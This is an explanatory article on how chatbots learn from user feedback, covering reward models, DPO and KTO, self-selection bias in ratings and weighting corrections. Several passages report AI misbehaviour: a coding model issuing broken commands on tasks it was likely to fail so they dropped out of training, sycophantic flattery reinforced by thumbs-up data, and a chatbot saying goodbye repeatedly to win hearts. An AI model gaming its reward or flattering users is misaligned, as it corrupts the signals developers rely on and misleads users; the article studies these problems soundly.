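# Learning values from the people an AI happens to interact with

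## What does it mean for an AI to learn values from interaction?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's reactions to the chatbots' answers. Some of these people are paid to compare answers. Others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button, rephrase a question or complain. A training procedure uses many such reactions to estimate which kinds of answer people tend to favour, and makes the chatbot more likely to produce them. Researchers often say the resulting system has learned human preferences, or human values. The feedback sample is the people who reacted, together with their reactions.

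A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes. Researchers first developed training on human feedback for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. Their judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

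### From one thumbs-up to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help word an apology to a landlord, likes the answer and presses thumbs-up. The resulting record contains more than the rating. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when someone rates an answer from its chatbot, Claude.

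*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used such records. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, the "Love" reaction, to a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The team labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and raised the share with hearts to 10% because hearts are so rare in ordinary traffic. Such a collection is preference data, meaning records of which of several responses a person preferred, or of whether a person liked a single response.

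The team then trained a separate, smaller model on these records to estimate the probability that a response would receive a heart. This is a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. Its scores then take the place of people's ratings, since it can score any number of responses that nobody has rated. If the apology to the landlord had been among the examples, the user's reaction would remain only as a tiny change in the reward model's weights.

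In the last stage, the chatbot wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the selected response went into the next round of training. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, scored responses to separate prompts, and the developers set the weight of each of the three models. Han and colleagues compared two versions, with a lighter and a heavier weight on hearts, against one that gave hearts no weight, testing each on at least a million prompts from live users. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lighter weight and by 28% with the heavier one (from about 1.0 to 1.28 per thousand messages). The chatbot also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of responses containing the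 word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the heavier version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This affected everyone who was given that version, including users who had never left a heart.

A company can quickly retrain a model on its interactions with users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into reward signals and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours.

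### The Bradley-Terry formula, RLHF, DPO and KTO

A heart or a thumb rates one response. The more usual format in research is a comparison, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers mostly rely on a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a number *r*, its reward, and assumes that

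P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take rewards of 2.0 and 0.9. The gap is 1.1 and the formula gives 0.75, so people should pick response 1 in three comparisons out of four. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

In training, the choices are known and the rewards are not, so the procedure adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. In the example, each choice of response 1 widens the gap between the rewards slightly, while each choice of response 2, which the model had given a 25% chance, narrows it three times as much. These adjustments balance when 75% of the choices favour response 1. The formula uses only the gap, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.9 would give the same prediction. A comparison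 therefore cannot show whether both responses were good or both were bad.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, training the reward model is the second of three steps. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used those rankings to train the reward model. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score as the language model drifts from its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble the ones people judged.

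*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can leave out the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, calculates the reward from the language model's own probabilities. A response scores highly if the model is now much more likely to write it than it was before DPO training. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rule for changing the weights directly. Training on each pair of responses raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, and pairs the model currently orders wrongly have the largest effect.

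DPO needs pairs of responses, but a thumbs-up rates only one. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each response. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Training raises liked responses above a baseline and pushes disliked ones below it, and an example loses its influence once its response is far from the baseline in either direction. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the liked examples. This is useful for feedback from ordinary use, where likes and dislikes arrive unpaired and in lopsided numbers.

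The choice between these methods can affect whose preference the model follows. Suppose that, for a certain prompt, most people prefer answer A and a minority prefers B. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that if the majority is narrow enough and the starting model leans strongly enough towards B, the optimal model under DPO will still produce B more often. KTO, in its default setting, moves the model towards A.

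### Adapting to one person and updating the shared model

A user who asks for short answers will get them for the rest of the conversation, because the request is now part of the text from which the model predicts. The model's weights do not change. Memory features carry this adaptation across conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved details and connected files to personalise what it writes for that user. This personalisation affects only that user, whereas training on the collected reactions of many users alters the weights that serve all of them.

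People easily confuse personalisation with training, and ChatGPT's settings for them overlap a little. The Memory setting controls personalisation, while "Improve the model for everyone" controls training. When the second is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats, so a preference that someone stated for their own convenience can influence the shared model.

The same training method can fit a model to one person or to many. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that learns from the user's next message instead of from ratings. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the method computes how probable each word of the original answer would have been had the complaint been known in advance, and makes the words that lose probability less likely in future. The researchers applied it to 14,000 logged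 conversations from many people, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. They also used it to fit a model to individual simulated users. Under idealised assumptions, the method pushes a personal model towards what its user wants, and a shared model towards a blend of what everyone in the data wants, weighted by how much each person wrote.

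It is the shared update that raises the question of whose values count, because there one person's reaction changes what strangers receive.

### The feedback sample and the affected population

The affected population is everyone whose life the system's behaviour touches, whether or not they use it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their feedback sample differed from this population. They wrote that InstructGPT followed the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly the contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. OpenAI's customers also had some influence because they supplied most of the prompts. The customers' own users had less, and the wider public had none.

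Some people affected by an AI system never use it. In the Stanford lecture *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) gives the example of personal AI agents that buy concert tickets at the best price. Each agent may do what its owner wants, but when many people have one, the agents compete and prices can spike. A fan without an agent then pays more and has no way to give the agents feedback.

The feedback sample and the affected population can come apart in several ways:

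- Participation is uneven, since only some people use a system, fewer of them give feedback, and a few give a great deal.
- Approval can depart from interest, as when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 flattered users, an effect that thumbs-up data had probably strengthened according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
- Some participants set out to do damage, like the users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016.
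- Participants who know that their ratings steer the model may report something other than their real opinion in order to pull it further their way.
- The developer or the AI can interfere with the record, as happened when Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding such cases from the training data.

### What choices can reveal about values

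Even if a sample represented people perfectly, it would be unclear what their choices are evidence of. A reward model can capture stable patterns in what people choose, including people outside the sample. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's predictions and the change in hearts that live users later gave. Ouyang and colleagues found that judges who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

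Calling those regularities values is a further step, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is often unjustified. A preference, as training uses the term, only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons. One person may pick the shorter of two medical answers because it is clearer, and another because the longer one was frightening. Their records are identical, but they would want different things from the next answer. Choices alone also cannot separate what people value from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The Bradley-Terry formula treats departures from a person's true ranking as random noise, but psychologists have documented many errors that consistently lean one way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept that language models learn much of the meaning of words such as "helpful" or "honest" from ordinary text, so feedback is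 not a model's only source of values.

Context adds to the difficulty because the same behaviour can come from different states of mind, depending on circumstances. A heart on a farewell message, for example, could mean that the conversation helped or could be good manners. The Stanford course slides *Whose Preferences?* call this the inversion problem.

A user's reaction also can't reflect anything the user didn't know. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small models that retrained every night on the day's apparent successes, as judged from users' reactions. In a simulated customer-service task, the customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. Of the attempts the system accepted as lessons, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The component that interpreted reactions had interpreted the thanks correctly. Because the customers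 were simulated, the figure is weak evidence of how often real people thank an agent for failed work, but the same error can occur whenever a polite person cannot check the result.

Some recorded choices may not express a settled preference. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons they had made three days before and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded choice for the opposite one, and that the usual measures of a reward model's quality did not reveal the resulting disorder in the labels.

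A large sample averages such noise away only if the noise is random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of feedback data and found that the inconsistency skewed the ratings in particular directions, which collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

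## Whose feedback reaches the training data?

Companies hire some of the people who give feedback, and others volunteer for public projects. The largest group is users whose ratings or behaviour a product records. Developers publish much less about these people than about the methods for learning from their feedback.

### Hired annotators and volunteers

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors and reported that the training data were almost entirely in English, as Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models*. But after 2022, the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds or training, according to an analysis cited by Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) in *Position*. For most of these models, outsiders cannot even check which countries the annotators live in.

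Academic researchers disclose more, though with large gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often stated how researchers recruited annotators and how many items they labelled, but often left out the annotators' language skills, pay and social background. Reporting improved over the period, but it was especially patchy in studies where people judge a model's output, which is the work most like making preference data. The counts are approximate because the language model agreed with carefully checked human labels only about as well as two people agreed with each other.

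Annotators also have limited control over what their judgements express. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers or clients often decide which values the labels should reflect. Developers may then merge the labels. In two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes. Yet major public datasets keep only one verdict per example, either from a single annotator or combined from several. Where the majority decides, an annotator who is regularly outvoted has almost no effect on the data.

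Some projects have collected feedback from a wider range of people. About 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, a 2023 effort to build an open chatbot, and the PRISM dataset holds ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. But a volunteer project still reaches only people who hear about it and have the time and interest to rate chatbot answers without pay.

### Users who react and users who leave

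Users rarely rate an AI's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google built for its own developers. It sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. They had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant and rated about 200 of its responses with a thumb up or down, which is 0.6% of turns, spread over 2% of conversations. Rates elsewhere are also low. Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), visitors to a public website that reviews research papers with AI voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%.

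Users give feedback more often in their next message than with buttons. Nam and colleagues had a language model check each follow-up prompt for signs of satisfaction or annoyance, which it found in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such remarks are less common in public chat logs. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or 3.8%, contained any feedback.

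Ratings and written follow-ups give opposite impressions of how users feel. Of 563,612 thumbs ratings that Claude users left, 79.8% were positive, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which describes the raters as a self-selected subset of users. Votes on the AI reviews also leaned positive, by 407 to 283. In the Google developers' written follow-ups, complaints outnumbered praise by about seven to one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found praise in only 1.25% of user messages and attributes this to people often closing the chat once they have what they need. Dissatisfied people stay to argue, and among the Google developers, conversations with a negative tone ran to about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones. These products and their users differ, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who trains on thumbs ratings will probably see a happier population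 than one who trains on follow-up messages.

Behaviour can also mislead a developer who treats it as a rating. The AI review website had a button for marking a comment as resolved, and a developer might take a press as evidence that the comment was useful. But users pressed it on 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. Apparently many were using it to get rid of comments they disliked.

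People who stop using a product drop out of its data. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates how much this can distort a survey of active users. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied. If all 60 come back next month but only 28 of the 40 dissatisfied users do, a survey of the remaining 88 will find 68% satisfied, although the product has not improved. In the Google data, developers whose messages had been more negative were slightly less likely to return (a correlation of 0.15).

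Less is known about how people who give feedback differ from other users. The most direct evidence dates from May 2023, when about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users that month for *Constraining Participation* (2024). Daily users were more likely than others to have rated responses with a thumbs up or down, and people who had worked with AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, but those figures partly reflect where the researchers advertised. The researchers also screened some participants on whether they had ever given feedback, so the survey can't show what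 share of users gives any.

### What companies' terms let them use

Whether a user's reactions can enter the training data depends first on their contract. Coding assistants are the clearest case because their makers have written openly about learning from live use. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on the activity of Free, Pro and Pro+ subscribers to its assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. The data include prompts, surrounding code, the suggestions a programmer accepted or changed, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They can also include code from a private project if the programmer uses Copilot while working on it. GitHub honours earlier opt-outs and describes the approach as established industry practice.

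GitHub does not train on the activity of Business and Enterprise customers. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that students and teachers with free Pro access are exempt too. The data therefore comes from individual subscribers who accept the arrangement or never change the setting. Before that, GitHub used the activity of Microsoft's employees, and it says their data raised the rate at which programmers accept suggestions. A programmer at a bank with an Enterprise contract may thus receive suggestions shaped by Microsoft staff and hobbyists without contributing any data. The bank probably wants this, since the exemption also protects its code.

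Other users can influence a model without supplying any training data. For Copilot's next-edit suggestions, which predict the change a programmer will want to make next, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft try them first. GitHub then sends a small share of real requests to the most promising ones and tracks how often users accept or hide the suggestions. Those users' responses help decide which model everyone gets.

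Cursor goes furthest in learning from live use. Its Tab model, which proposes a programmer's next action, handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject and releases new versions throughout the day. Cursor also trains Composer on users' responses, and part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes. In a live test, the improved model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Jackson and colleagues describe the training process in some detail but do not mention consent or a way to decline. Neither they nor GitHub, in its announcement, say how many people contribute or who they are, and GitHub does not say how many have opted out.

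Among general chatbots, ChatGPT also lets users switch training off, but as described earlier, conversations they rate may still be used. People who refused training can therefore re-enter the sample, but only through conversations they felt strongly enough to rate.

### What stops people giving useful feedback

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and the other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks. The researchers sorted the obstacles into four barriers:

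- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the task, and the user restarts or gives up instead of correcting it.
- Verifiability: checking an answer takes effort, so a user in a hurry accepts it on a "gut check".
- Communication: the user can see that something is wrong but cannot put it into words.
- Informativeness: the user repeats the request or writes something like "Improve the flow", which gives the system little to work with.

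Several of the less experienced participants had not known that they could give feedback. This was also the most common reason in the 2023 survey, cited by 35% of the 78 respondents who had never given any. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each barrier is, but they suggest that people often stay silent or complain vaguely because giving useful feedback takes effort and know-how, more than because they don't care. In a second study, 20 people tried both ChatGPT and a version with aids for giving feedback, and they gave more and better feedback with the aids. So the design of an interface partly determines whose feedback appears in the data.

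The same is true of what people can complain about. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay and inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no feedback tool. The rest almost always included requests for negative feedback, but requests for positive feedback were less common or less detailed. Lists of ready-made complaints always covered issues such as accuracy and relevance, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put those options in a submenu.

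The researchers also tested their own prototype on 13 American eBay users, aged 36 to 70. Some of those who had to report a serious harm looked for another way to do it because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. The sample was small and came from one company's customers, but the problem is serious. If people take their gravest complaints to customer support or a legal form, the team that trains the model may never see them.

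### From a hundred thousand tenants to sixty ratings

Suppose that 100,000 tenants in a country have fallen behind on rent, like the tenant who asks a chatbot to help word an apology to a landlord. Perhaps 80,000 of them have a suitable device, a connection and a language the chatbot handles well. Half of those, 40,000, choose to use this chatbot. One in ten of these users, 4,000, brings up the late rent with it, while the others ask a friend or would rather not tell a company about their debts. If 2% of these conversations receive a rating, as at Google, there are 80 ratings. Quality checks remove a quarter of them, so 60 reach the training data. Apart from the 2%, these numbers are invented. The landlords who receive the letters are excluded from the start, unless they also use the chatbot.

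Losing tenants at each stage would do little harm if every kind of tenant were equally likely to pass, but modest differences multiply across stages. If confident English speakers are 1.25 times as likely as other tenants to pass each of the five stages, they are about three times (1.25⁵) as likely to end up in the data. If the two groups started out equal in size, confident English speakers would then supply about 45 of the 60 ratings and other tenants about 15. Starting with ten times as many tenants would produce 600 ratings in the same proportion.

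The last stage, the quality check, also selects people. A method that learns from follow-up messages has to skip every conversation in which the user wrote only once, which was a third of those in the Google sample. When recruiting paid respondents for their survey, Cooper and Zafiroglu accepted only fluent English speakers with at least ten previous submissions and an approval rate of 95% or more. There are good reasons for these rules, but they favour people who are practised at this kind of task. Such choices can change the labels, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when removing inconsistent annotators reversed many majority verdicts.

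### When an AI does the judging

AI developers increasingly use language models to make judgements that people used to make. Sometimes the model only interprets a person's reaction. When Nam and colleagues classified software developers' messages, the model at first misclassified pasted error reports as complaints, so they had to add a step to separate out what the person had written. Even then, its labels matched those of human readers in only 75% of the cases they checked. In other systems, an AI compares the responses without any reaction from a user or annotator. Sharma and colleagues describe such synthetic feedback as a scalable alternative to human feedback, but think it cannot fully capture the context and cultural perspectives that people bring.

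Whoever writes an AI judge's instructions decides what counts as a good answer. *Who's in Charge?* prints in full a set of instructions for finding conversations in which Claude might weaken people's grip on reality or their own judgement. The judge was to treat astrology as harmless when a person uses it for reflection, and as a distortion of reality when the chatbot presents it as fact that overrides medical evidence. Many people, though not all, would agree with that line. The judge was also to mark down responses that told users what to do in matters of value in a way that bypassed their own judgement.

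A reward model trained on people's preferences can rank replies the opposite way. In one of the researchers' test conversations, a tired user who has a deadline and has not eaten asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply gives orders, and the other offers much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The reward model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, although the second was better by the researchers' standard. The researchers used their judge to study conversations and not to train Claude, but a developer who trained a chatbot on the judge's verdicts would push it away from the kind of reply that the reward model scores highly.

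People can check an AI judge against human opinion, but the check may rest on a very small sample. Researchers tested the version that rated how serious each problem was by comparing its ratings with 350 ratings that one person gave to 50 English-language conversations. The two matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96%.

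## How does an unrepresentative sample change what is learned?

A skewed feedback sample can teach a model the opposite of what most people prefer, even if everyone in it answers honestly. Suppose 100,000 people each show a chatbot a draft letter to a landlord. The chatbot can either say candidly that the second paragraph sounds angry or flatter the writer. Of these people, 60,000 would prefer candour and 40,000 would prefer flattery, but only 1% of the first group leave a rating, compared with 3% of the second. The developer receives 600 votes for candour and 1,200 for flattery, so two thirds of the votes favour what the minority prefers.

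### How the minority's choice earns the higher reward

The Bradley-Terry formula links vote shares to rewards. Solved for the gap between the two rewards, it gives

reward of flattery − reward of candour = ln(share preferring flattery / share preferring candour)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the whole population the gap is ln(40/60), or −0.41, so candour should get the higher reward. For the people who left ratings it is ln(1,200/600), or +0.69. The sample has shifted the gap by 1.10, which is the logarithm of 3, the ratio between the two response rates. Flattery comes out ahead whenever its supporters are more than 1.5 times as likely to respond, because candour's supporters outnumber them by 1.5 to 1.

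Training can magnify this error. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, set out the standard theory of RLHF, in which the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is as likely to flatter as to be candid, the ideal model would flatter in fewer than 2% of its replies when trained on the whole population's preferences, but in 99.9% when trained on the skewed sample. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, but it pushes in the same direction.

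The developer could not detect this systematic tilt from the reward model's scores, because the scores fit the recorded votes perfectly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes such a tilt as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution."

### Why more ratings do not help

A hundred times as many users would vote in the same proportions, so the gap would still be +0.69. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities:

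error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error, which is the sample average minus the population average, equals ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ. Here ρ is the correlation, across the population, between responding and having the preference, and f is the share of people who respond. The standard deviation of the preference is σ, which is at most 0.5 for a choice between two options. This identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample as long as people's recorded answers are true.

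In the landlord example, f is 1.8%, σ is 0.49 and ρ is 0.074. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.27, the difference between the true 40% and the observed 67%. A random sample of three or four people would typically be off by about as much.

The formula includes the share of people who respond, but not their number. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny, typically about 0.00003 in a population of a billion. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps ρ small.

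Even a very weak correlation between what people prefer and whether they respond can make a huge sample no more accurate than a small random one. Suppose half of a billion users prefer candour and respond at a rate of 0.95%, while the other half prefer flattery and respond at 1.05%. A developer would hardly notice the difference, and ρ is only 0.005, but 52.5% of the ten million ratings collected would favour flattery. That error of 2.5 percentage points is typical of a random sample of about 400 people. The usual formula for the margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would give 0.03 points. Because this margin shrinks as the sample grows, more data can make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

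The figure of 0.005 comes from the American presidential election of 2016. Using a large survey, Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. By a rough guess, all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign together reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, their answers were about as informative as those of 400 randomly chosen voters. With a correlation of 0.05, even answers from half the electorate would be no more informative than that. Meng could estimate the correlation only because the election had shown the true result. A sample alone is not enough to calculate it, because everyone in the sample has responded.

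Meng's identity is about averages, so it applies directly to votes on one pair of responses. But a reward model also generalises between prompts, so its error on any particular prompt may be larger or smaller than the identity gives.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

In 2021, an unrepresentative survey of American Facebook users overestimated how many adults had been vaccinated against COVID-19, even though about 250,000 people responded each week. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey's estimates with official records. By late May the survey's estimate was 70% of adults, while the actual figure was 53%, according to a summary from Harvard (2021). Bradley and colleagues calculated that a week's responses in April gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer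 than ten people.

A much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 people in each round, was far more accurate. The official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Small size alone did not make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

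The Facebook survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. So a developer can't assume that skewed ratings will still show correctly whether a new version is an improvement. Meta's reward model predicted changes in the rate of hearts very accurately, but those hearts came from the same self-selected kind of user, so that test could not have exposed this kind of error.

### What weighting can repair

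A developer who knows how likely each kind of person is to respond can easily correct for the unrepresentative sample in the landlord example. Suppose that everyone who prefers candour uses the chatbot for work, everyone who prefers flattery uses it for companionship, and the developer can tell the two uses apart. The developer counts 60,000 work users and 40,000 companionship users in the traffic logs, and calculates that 1% of the work users and 3% of the companionship users responded. Inverse-probability weighting divides each vote by the response rate of the voter's group, so a work user's vote counts for 100 people and a companionship user's for 33.3. The weighted totals are 60,000 for candour and 40,000 for flattery, and the reward gap returns to −0.41.

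Survey researchers often correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Work users make up 60% of the population and a third of the sample, so they get a weight of 1.8, while company users get 0.6. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this to annotators. Its method converts the weights to whole numbers and copies each annotator's labels that many times, which produces a dataset with the population's proportions. The developer needs to know the annotators' characteristics and have reliable population figures.

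A developer can also choose whether to give equal weight to each rating or to each person. The Stanford course slides give the example of an AI assistant that learns from past peer reviews at a scientific conference. Senior researchers write more reviews, so a model that treats every review equally mostly learns their style. Giving each reviewer the same total weight removes this advantage but makes the results noisier, because they depend more on people who wrote only one or two reviews.

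Weighting generally adds noise. If only one in a thousand members of some group responds, each response stands for a thousand people, so a single careless click moves the estimate as much as a thousand users would. Meng points out that small errors in an estimated response rate can produce enormous weights. If nobody in a group responds, there is nothing to weight, as with the landlords who receive the letters and the users who have given up on the chatbot.

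Weighting also corrects only for recorded characteristics. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by almost 20 points. A US Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people at the same time weighted by education, age, sex and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in a rural area contributed to the error, because both are correlated with vaccination and probably with answering surveys. The Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about political preference, so it could not weight by it.

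### When displeased users respond more often

Weighting by group assumes that, within each group, people with different opinions are equally likely to respond. This will often be false for chatbot ratings, because being pleased or annoyed gives people a reason to leave one.

Suppose a group has 10,000 users, of whom 8,000 are satisfied and 2,000 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the developer gets 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. The group's overall response rate is 1.6%, so each rating gets a weight of 62.5, and the developer estimates that 5,000 users are satisfied and 5,000 are not. Weighting does not change the proportions because every rating in the group gets the same weight. More ratings of this kind would not reveal the error either, because a group with 5,000 satisfied users and 5,000 dissatisfied ones, all responding at a rate of 1.6%,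 would also produce 80 of each.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, used a simulation to measure how much unrepresentative feedback distorts estimates of AI response quality. They took about 10,000 AI responses on 18 topics, classed 62.5% of the responses as good based on GPT-4 scores, and simulated users who rated some of them. In every run, users' likelihood of rating a response varied by topic. In most runs, dissatisfied users were also more likely to give a rating than satisfied ones, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The researchers then estimated the share of good responses from the simulated ratings. The table shows the errors in three of these estimates, in percentage points.

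| Dissatisfied users respond up to | Raw ratings | Weighted by response rate | With assumptions about who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| as often as satisfied users | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times as often | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times as often | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times as often | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by response rate worked almost perfectly when only the topic affected who responded, and it failed badly otherwise. For each topic, the ratings provide only the number of responses and the number of positive ones. These two counts can't determine all three unknowns: the share of good answers and the separate response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

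To get round this, Morandi and Viswanathan assumed for the estimates in the last column that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to respond, with some leeway around both figures. This kept the error below 13 points throughout, but the estimates were imprecise. In the run with a maximum of ten, the estimated share of good responses was between 38% and 72%.

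The researchers' claim that any company can get these two facts from its feedback records seems too optimistic. The records show how many conversations received a thumbs-up, but not how many users were satisfied, which is what the company is trying to find out. The simulation was a favourable test of the method because the assumed 7% was also the average rate at which satisfied users responded. Complaints may also not be overrepresented in every product. Four fifths of the thumbs ratings that Claude users left were positive, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether most users were satisfied or dissatisfied users just didn't leave ratings. A developer could find out by asking a random selection of users for their opinion and working hard to get answers from nearly all of them.

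### Correcting for silence and for biased judges

The problem is harder still when a developer learns from behaviour such as copying an answer. A user who copies an answer probably likes it, but one who doesn't copy it may like it just as much. People often copy a good factual answer and rarely copy a good reply in a chat. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed training two estimators together, one for the probability that the user likes a response and one for the probability that a user who likes it would show this through an action such as copying.

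Suppose the estimated probability that a user liked a response is 80%, and the user doesn't copy it. If the response is a chat reply that only 10% of satisfied users would copy, this is weak evidence of dislike, and the estimate falls only to 78%. If it is a factual answer that 90% of them would copy, the estimate falls to 29%. Training repeats this calculation for every response that nobody copied and uses the results as labels for the reward model.

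The researchers tested the method on three public datasets after removing most of the ratings to imitate ordinary use. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, the new method explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a reward model that treated every missing reaction as a dislike. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, the figures were 52% and 15%. Conventional weighting by response rate also explained 15% on UltraFeedback, because it still counted missing reactions as dislikes.

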